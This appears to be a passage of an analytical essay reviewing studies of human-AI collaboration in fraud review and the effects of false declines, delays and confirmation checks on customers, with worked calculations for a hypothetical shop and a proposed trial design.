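Explanations helped more in a field experiment on loans. *1 + 1 > 2?* studies evaluators at a large Asian microloan company who worked with a machine that predicted which borrowers would default. The evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only its explanations or only a large amount of information about the borrower. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone. The paper attributes this to evaluators rethinking cases and connecting newly available facts with others they had overlooked.

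The default rate could also have fallen because evaluators became stricter, since rejected applicants cannot default. The paper also reports more accurate predictions, so strictness is less likely to be the full explanation. If the result carries over to fraud, an explanation is useful when the analyst has plenty of other evidence to check it against. In interviews, the fraud analysts similarly asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the order, and for a record of how accurate such explanations had been.

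### Evidence from outside the model

A phone call to the customer can settle a case that the order data can't. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that escalated orders always end in the correct decision because the analysts told them this was very likely, but nobody measured it. Calling customers is also too slow to use widely. At ten minutes each, escalating all of the invented shop's flagged orders after the shift would take 556 hours a day, or about 70 people working eight hours each.

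*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports similar measurements from a large fact-checking experiment. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They could look things up, and did so for about 64% of statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates using labelled statements.

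In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 62% of the time when the AI was completely unsure, at 50%. For each possible estimate x, the researchers compared people's accuracy, V(x), with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. People were more accurate than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%.

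The researchers then tested several ways of dividing the work on new participants, who each judged 40 statements:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

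This is good evidence for sending uncertain cases to people under ordinary conditions. The gain over the AI alone was 1.6 percentage points, and almost all of it came from choosing the right cases for people to review. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases made no significant difference, so a firm that hid uncertain scores from its reviewers might lose little accuracy.

The experiment also shows why people did worse than the AI when it was confident. They made less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the probability at 50%. They were also overconfident, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own information, and that the reduced effort did only modest harm. This is nearly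 the opposite of anchoring, so a firm's reviewers may follow the score too little rather than too closely.

The main problem with this design for a fraud team after a lockdown is that it relies on calibrated estimates. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI when the data change slowly. After a sudden change, the AI may be just as confident about statements it now gets wrong, and people would never see those statements.

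### Cases unlike the training data

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested the expectation that people do best on cases unlike those in the model's training data. It used three tasks unrelated to fraud. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or what a person's profession was, based on a short online biography. The researchers trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and on the longer biographies. They then tested the AI and 1,296 online workers per task on familiar cases and on unfamiliar ones (younger defendants and shorter biographies).

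This is how accurate people and the AI were when each worked alone:

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's lead over people shrank in every task, mostly because the AI became less accurate. In the two tasks about defendants, its accuracy fell by 13.4 and 9.4 percentage points, while people's fell by about 5. Guessing would have scored 50% on these tasks, so neither was much use for judging young defendants. People did better on the unfamiliar biographies than on the familiar ones, but the AI was still well ahead. Human review has to do more than match the model to justify its cost.

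Other participants made their decisions with help from the AI. They never significantly outperformed the AI alone on unfamiliar cases, whatever kind of help they got. Liu and colleagues had given them a good chance to do so by dividing the cases to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible and choosing, from five random samples, the one with the largest drop. However, in the tasks about defendants, people were less likely to go along with the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, though this wasn't true with biographies.

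The workers were not judges or probation officers, and professionals might have done better. On the other hand, the switch to younger defendants was a change only for the AI, which had been trained on older ones. The workers did not have years of experience with older defendants that could mislead them, whereas a fraud analyst in April 2020 had years of experience with shoppers from before the pandemic.

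*Warnings and Endorsements*, another study outside fraud, identifies the mistake of applying the same correction to all of an AI's predictions when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together. Suppose the predictions are 2 too high for familiar cases and 20 too high for unfamiliar ones. A person who has noticed that the predictions run high may subtract 8 every time, which is too much for the familiar cases and far too little for the unfamiliar ones. In an online experiment, participants who saw a mixture of cases were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind.

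Warning labels on unusual cases reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, labels endorsing ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. A fraud team's queue also mixes unusual and ordinary cases after a change in consumer behaviour, so similar labels might be an easy way to improve review.

However, the warnings in the experiment depended on whether a case's features were outliers compared with the training data, so, like Pearson's filter, they would probably miss the invented shop's orders above $200. It would be more useful to warn analysts that this type of order is now more than five times as common as it was last month. It is unknown whether analysts would respond well to this.

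### When the change is new to reviewers too

The 2021 fraud experiment provides some unintended evidence, which suggests that analysts adapt little to a change in the fraud rate. Nearly half of the orders these analysts reviewed in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the 2022 experiment, which kept the actual rate. Without the score, they refused 25% of the orders in the 2021 experiment and 22% in the 2022 experiment, although one would expect them to refuse far more when fraud is three times as common.

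Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts' prior expectations about the fraud rate may have affected the results. That would explain why the analysts hardly changed how many orders they refused. They also had little chance to discover a change in that rate, since they got no feedback on their decisions during the tests. The comparison between the experiments isn't exact, because the first one didn't let analysts escalate an order.

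In a lockdown, the analysts would err in the opposite direction, by refusing too many orders. The share of fraud in the invented shop's queue falls from 12.9% to 4.2%. If its analysts kept refusing 17% of the orders they review, as the real analysts did when shown the score, they would refuse about 567 a day. Only 140 of the flagged orders are fraudulent, so they would turn away at least 427 honest customers a day even if they caught every fraud.

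Analysts in the 2022 experiment said that in live work they do get periodic feedback on how well they are doing and which orders they got wrong. But label delay and selective labels affect this feedback too, so it comes late and rarely covers the honest customers they refused. It could therefore teach analysts to be stricter just when they should be more lenient.

The analysts said that their managers often tell them what to aim for, and that the criteria can change with the time of year, for example on Black Friday. In the first week of a lockdown, a manager could tell the team to expect honest customers with new addresses and unusual shopping baskets. This would take a few minutes, while the invented shop needs 101 days to replace its model. That speed may be the best practical reason to rely on people soon after behaviour changes, although none of these experiments tested whether such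 instructions improve decisions. The instructions would also backfire if the manager were wrong and thieves had caused the change.

### Long queues and AI assistants

These experiments were too short and too easy to measure the fatigue of a team whose queue has been three times its normal length for weeks. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, the median participant finished in 44 minutes, and people became faster, and possibly more accurate, as they worked. One of the fraud analysts said that the experiment was much less stressful than real work, because there were far fewer orders to review in the time available. The measured accuracy of 82% may therefore overestimate how accurate a team would be in a crisis, but nobody knows by how much.

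AI systems might relieve the pressure by doing part of the analyst's work, such as collecting records, comparing addresses and drafting a conclusion. *FAA Framework*, the paper on automating fraud investigations, takes this approach. The experiments with fraud analysts used only scores and lists of features, so we can't tell from them how well such an assistant would perform.

In an August 2026 version of the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. They base this estimate on the earlier participants' accuracy and the new model's estimates, not on a new experiment with people. The result also may not apply to fraud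 detection, because the statements concern publicly recorded facts. A better model can be trained on more of those facts, but the same order data would still not show who is using the card.

An AI assistant could perhaps check an order by contacting the customer, as a senior analyst does. To show that this works, a vendor would have to report how many fraudulent and how many honest orders the assistant and the analyst together classified correctly. The test should use orders whose true status is known, preferably ones placed after a change in buying habits. Figures for time saved would not be enough, because in the 2022 experiment the score alone cut the average review time by 35% and the analysts still missed half the fraud.

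## What refusals and reviews do to customers

The fraud analysts in those experiments took about a minute on average to decide on an order, but the customer also waits while the order is in the queue. Review can let through honest purchases that the firm would otherwise have refused, but it also delays some that the firm would have approved. If an analyst approves a fraudulent order, the cardholder has to get her money back.

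### What customers do after a false decline

Fiserv, which runs card services for banks, studied the records of 20 million US debit cardholders. Davie (2020), a vice president of the firm, reports in *False Dichotomy* that 20% of cardholders stop using a card after more than one false decline within six months, and that average monthly spending per card drops by 15% over the six months after the last false decline. He then suggests that around 20% may give up the card "after a false decline", but the data don't support this, because the figure covers only cards with at least two. In CUInsight's *Fiserv and Mastercard help financial institutions approve more genuine transactions*, Fiserv itself describes the result as a 20% fall in the number of active cards.

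Customers who had false declines had already been spending more on their cards than other customers. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports that those who later had two or more false declines had been spending $2,100 a month, compared with $1,450 for those who later had one and around $850 for those who had none. People who use a card more have more chances to be refused. They may also be refused in unusually busy months, for instance while moving house, after which their spending would have fallen anyway. American Banker describes the 15% as a drop compared with cards that had no declines. That comparison would remove seasonal changes, but not the fall in spending that follows an unusually busy month.

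Customers also stop using some cards every month for ordinary reasons, and neither account gives that rate for cards with no refusals. So 20% is better treated as an upper estimate of the harm from repeated refusals than as the effect of a single refusal.

### What customers do after a fraud

The records on fraud victims are better. Somanchi and Telang (2016), in *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty*, used up to five years of data from a large US bank. They matched each victim with three similar customers who had reported no fraud, using characteristics such as account balance and time with the bank. They then counted how many closed all their accounts within six months:

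| Customers | Number | Left within six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fraud (matched) | 59,764 | 3.8% |
| Fraud, refunded by the bank | 20,104 | 6.7% |
| Disputed charge, refunded by the merchant | 3,034 | 5.7% |
| Customer withdrew the claim | 1,210 | 5.5% |
| Bank rejected the claim | 1,962 | 13.1% |

Somanchi and Telang estimated that a refunded fraud made customers 3.2 percentage points more likely to leave the bank, after adjusting for age, balance and other differences. The estimate fell to about one point when they compared victims only with other victims who stayed longer. These customers left even though the bank normally refunded them within ten days.

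Customers left most often when the bank decided that a disputed charge was valid and refused to reimburse them. Some of them had probably forgotten a purchase or were lying. Still, the result suggests that people react badly when a bank doesn't believe them, and a false decline may make customers feel the same way.

A later version of the research, *Mitigating Churn After Online Financial Fraud* (Somanchi, Kanuri and Telang, 2025), found that victims were 41% more likely to leave than other customers if the bank couldn't say who was responsible, but 62% less likely to leave if it could. The second estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 31% to 94%. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 results, in which customers whose refund came from an identified merchant left slightly more often than customers without fraud. The bank identified who was responsible in only about 13%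 of cases, according to *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases*, an article by the researchers in the Cobb County Courier. If the two estimates apply to 87% and 13% of victims, the average victim was about 27% more likely to leave than other customers.

Fiserv's 20% can't be compared directly with the one to three points for fraud, so it doesn't show that false declines drive away far more customers than fraud does. Fiserv counted cards that fell out of use after repeated refusals, including those that would have fallen out of use anyway. Somanchi and Telang counted people who closed every account, after subtracting the normal rate of closure, and changing banks is much harder than no longer using a card.

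### Surveys and some well-travelled numbers

Independent surveys mostly cover real fraud. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked more than 400 victims of fraud or attempted fraud how their bank had handled it, and DIGIT, a news site, reports that 83% were satisfied. PSR's *APP fraud survey 2025* (2025), the UK payments regulator's survey of people tricked into sending money by bank transfer, found that victims who got money back were more likely to say they trusted their bank more afterwards. A customer whose bank has blocked an honest purchase is in a different position, because the bank has not protected her from any fraud.

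Many of the industry's claims about false declines come from *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015), a press release from the research firm Javelin. The release claims that 15% of cardholders had a purchase wrongly declined in the previous year, that these purchases were worth almost $118 billion, and that 39% of the affected cardholders abandoned the card.

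The release describes a survey of 3,200 US adults. If all of them held cards, about 480 had been wrongly declined, and the 39% represents fewer than 200 people, who were reporting their own behaviour from memory. The $118 billion is an estimate by Javelin's analysts of the value of declined purchases, not of lost sales, and American Banker points out that many cardholders try other cards until one works. Three years later, Marchini (2018), in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, gave Javelin's figure for 2017 as 6.7% of consumers, less than half the earlier one. In 2020, Davie still gave the figure as "one in six".

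The figure of $443 billion is a forecast and can't serve as evidence of what happened in the pandemic. PaymentsJournal's *Financial institutions ease cardholder frustration by addressing transaction false declines* correctly presents it as the research firm Aite Group's projection of losses in 2021. But *The Lifetime Impact of Ecommerce False Declines, Generation by Generation*, from ClearSale, a company that sells fraud protection, calls it the "actual cost" of false declines worldwide each year. Aite's estimate for 2018, $331 billion, covered only the United States, so the later figure may not be global either.

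Vendors also survey people about what they would do after a false decline. ClearSale found that 40% of respondents in 2021 and 42% in 2023 said they would boycott the online shop. In FICO's *Survey* of UK bank customers, 35% said they would switch provider if it wrongly declined an online purchase three or four times. People who say they would leave may not do so. FICO also reports, with less publicity, that just over 60% of UK consumers stayed positive or neutral about their provider after a declined purchase.

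### Delay and intrusive checks

None of these records or surveys separates the effect of delaying a purchase from that of refusing it. Individual cases do show what a check can involve.

After an IT failure at the British bank TSB in April 2018, a customer called Harriet tried to move some of her parents' money to another bank. Like shoppers in spring 2020, she had a good reason to behave unusually. TSB, which had tightened its monitoring, blocked the transfer and suspended the account, according to Which?'s *Banking meltdowns could leave two thirds of customers vulnerable to payment issues* (2020). She couldn't resolve the problem by phone, and at a branch she waited more than two hours while staff tried to reach the call centre.

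In New Zealand, a bank delayed a customer's $500,000 payment for gold because it feared a scam, and he complained that the price of gold had risen while he waited. According to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman* (2026), the bank had the right to check the payment, but he accepted $1,500 from the bank for how it had communicated the reason. Customers may mind an unexplained wait more than an explained one, although one complaint can't show how much more.

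Fraud warnings are unpleasant even when they are correct. In McKinsey's *A new approach to fighting fraud while enhancing customer experience*, 70% of surveyed fraud victims said they had felt anxious, stressed, displeased or frustrated when warned. Experiencing fraud nevertheless raised their satisfaction with the provider on average, though the effect depended heavily on how the provider handled the case. The survey covered only victims, so it did not measure how customers react to warnings about legitimate purchases.

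### Asking the cardholder

A firm can also ask the cardholder whether a purchase is hers. She still knows the answer after a lockdown begins, but an analyst has to infer it from signs, such as a new address, whose meaning may have just changed. Her reply also gives the firm a label within minutes, long before any chargeback.

The most detailed field figures come from *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021), which reports on Daredevil, software that asks customers to scan their payment card with their phone's camera. A thief who has only the card number should find this hard to do. Over three months, a large international app used the test on 12,474 suspicious transactions. Daredevil passed 7,612 of them, or 61%, and only 12 of those led to chargebacks. If the app had refused every suspicious transaction, it would have turned away about 7,600 purchases that nobody later disputed.

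The paper reports a false negative rate of 0.16% (12 out of 7,612), but this is the share of passed transactions that proved fraudulent, not the share of frauds that Daredevil passed. Daredevil missed about 0.25% of frauds if all 4,862 blocked transactions were fraudulent, but about 11% if only 100 were. The company behind the app didn't share how many of the blocked customers were honest, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, or how many people gave up because they didn't have their card at hand.

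McKinsey describes a bank that tried two lighter methods. It sent some customers a phone alert that they could swipe to confirm a purchase, and in other cases it approved small purchases that it would previously have denied, then emailed the customer. McKinsey says lost sales and fraud-management costs fell and satisfaction rose, but it gives no numbers and doesn't name the bank. In American Banker, Davie makes a similar proposal for "slightly risky" purchases by people who use Fiserv's card app. Approving the purchase first saves the customer from waiting, but a thief may already have the goods by the time the customer replies, so this method suits cheap purchases best.

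Confirmation has weaknesses that a good analyst can sometimes make up for:

- A shop usually has only the phone number and email address on the order. If a thief placed it, the message goes to the thief. The card issuer has the owner's real details, so the shop needs the issuer's help or a test like Daredevil's.
- Thieves can take over a phone number. Roddel (2025), in *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers*, mentions this among the ways around two-factor checks.
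- A customer whom a swindler has talked into paying will confirm the payment, because she did make it. The New Zealand bank couldn't have settled its doubts about the gold with a text message.
- Honest people may ignore the message. Which?'s *Revealed the best and worst banks for dealing with card fraud* (2019) sensibly advises caution with unsolicited texts and calls, yet 39% of debit card respondents had learned of actual or attempted fraud when their bank contacted them to check transactions.

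In April 2021, Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond* advised banks to tell cardholders to expect more verification requests than usual. It also warned that excessive checks could lead people to use a different card.

### When a delay loses more customers than it keeps

Suppose the invented shop's model has flagged 1,000 genuine orders after the change in habits, and 20% of the customers whom the shop refuses never come back. The 20% is Fiserv's figure for repeated declines, so it is probably too high for one refusal. Suppose also that 4% of customers never return if the shop holds their order for a day and then approves it, and that analysts refuse 12% of genuine orders, as the real analysts who saw the model's score did.

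Suppose that the card issuer sends the confirmation message, that 80% of honest customers reply within minutes, and that the request drives away 1% of those who reply. The rest of those who reply notice no delay.

| Policy | Refused | Held for a day, then approved | Customers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse all | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Review all | 120 | 880 | 59 |
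| Message, refuse if no reply | 200 | 0 | 48 |
| Message, review if no reply | 24 | 176 | 20 |

Review keeps 141 customers if the shop would otherwise have refused all 1,000 of these orders, but the delay loses 59 if it would have approved them all. The two effects cancel out if the shop would have refused about 300. If it would have refused fewer, review loses more customers than it keeps. This could easily happen at a firm that sends its borderline cases to human reviewers, because it would have approved many of them.

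Review also stops some fraud. But at the real analysts' error rates, reviewing the whole queue after the shift cost the shop more than approving everything, even without counting customers who leave because of a delay.

A one-day wait is optimistic after an abrupt shift. The shop's model flags 3,334 orders a day, and its analysts can review 1,088. If they reviewed every flagged order in turn, 15,722 would be waiting after a week, and a newly flagged order would wait about two weeks. If a longer wait drives away 12% of the delayed customers instead of 4%, review loses 130 customers per 1,000 and breaks even only if the shop would otherwise have refused about 650 of those 1,000.

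Messages would help most by shortening the queue. If 80% of honest customers confirm their orders and no thief can, analysts are left with 779 orders a day, which they can finish. Combining messages with review works better here than either alone, because analysts spend their time on the people who didn't answer. This depends on the assumed reply rate. If only half of the honest customers replied, 1,737 orders a day would remain and the queue would grow again.

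### Who bears the errors

Some honest customers are more likely to be refused than others. In ClearSale's *Merchants* (2020), the company's Rafael Lourenco says fraud software will flag first-time online shoppers who are avoiding stores, because they have no purchase history. He recommends reviewing flagged orders manually instead of refusing them automatically. However, ClearSale gives no error rates for first-time shoppers, and it profits from concern about false declines.

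An account with no history is also at a disadvantage when people investigate it. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close customer’s accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction*, a New Zealand customer had left three new accounts unused for six months. Then she received $1,756 that the sender said had been obtained under false pretences. The bank froze her accounts and later closed them. Although the case involved an incoming payment rather than a purchase, an analyst reviewing a new customer's first order also has no ordinary behaviour to weigh against one suspicious event.

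Newcomers may also be more likely to leave if fraud gets through. Roddel reports that customers with short relationships and few contacts with the bank were more likely to leave when it couldn't identify the thief. Somanchi and Telang stated in 2016 that the effect was larger for long-standing customers, so this finding isn't settled. Approving more first-time orders would spare some newcomers a refusal but expose others to fraud.

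Shoppers who buy from abroad face more refusals too. *Declined card transactions*, an analysis of online card payments in the European Economic Area and the UK, found that 18% of cross-border transactions failed, compared with 10% of domestic ones. Technical faults and other problems also cause declines, so the gap doesn't measure false suspicion of fraud. PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* reports that nearly three in ten consumers said their last failed retail payment failed because the bank had flagged it as suspicious. Younger people's declines may be due as much to tight budgets as to fraud models, so the difference between generations doesn't measure false suspicion either.

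Firms also choose which customers to protect from wrong declines. FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* describes a rule under which most high spenders would get fewer wrong declines, in exchange for some additional fraud. This makes commercial sense, and heavy users seem to have more purchases at risk, judging by the Fiserv figures. But if a firm also gives high spenders priority in a crowded review queue, people with small or new accounts wait longest. First-time shoppers who give up may never appear in the firm's figures on lost customers, because they were not yet customers.

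### The comparison that would settle it

None of the studies above links human review of uncertain purchases to customer satisfaction after an abrupt change in behaviour. Fiserv measured refusals in general, the bank study measured fraud, and McKinsey's bank tested messages but published no figures. FICO's claim that its clients refused few purchases in 2020 doesn't cover how long customers waited or whether they came back.

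A firm could measure how refusals and reviews affect customers by extending the random trial suggested earlier for comparing analysts with the model. Besides the review and refusal groups, the trial would need one group whose purchases are approved and another that receives confirmation messages, and it would have to start within days of the change. The firm would record how long each decision took and whether the customer completed the purchase, retried with another card or complained. A short survey could measure satisfaction, but it should include refused customers, who are the least likely to answer. Six months later, the firm would compare spending and departures across the four groups, keeping each customer in the group first assigned. It would also need separate results for new and established customers, and the fraud losses in each group.

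This wouldn't take an enormous sample. Suppose 3.8% of customers normally leave within six months, as in the bank's matched group, and review raises that to 4.8%. A firm would need about 6,500 honest customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The invented shop flags enough customers to fill all four groups in just over eight days. A smaller shop could pool its results with other shops, or leave out the refusal group, which would also spare those customers the experiment.
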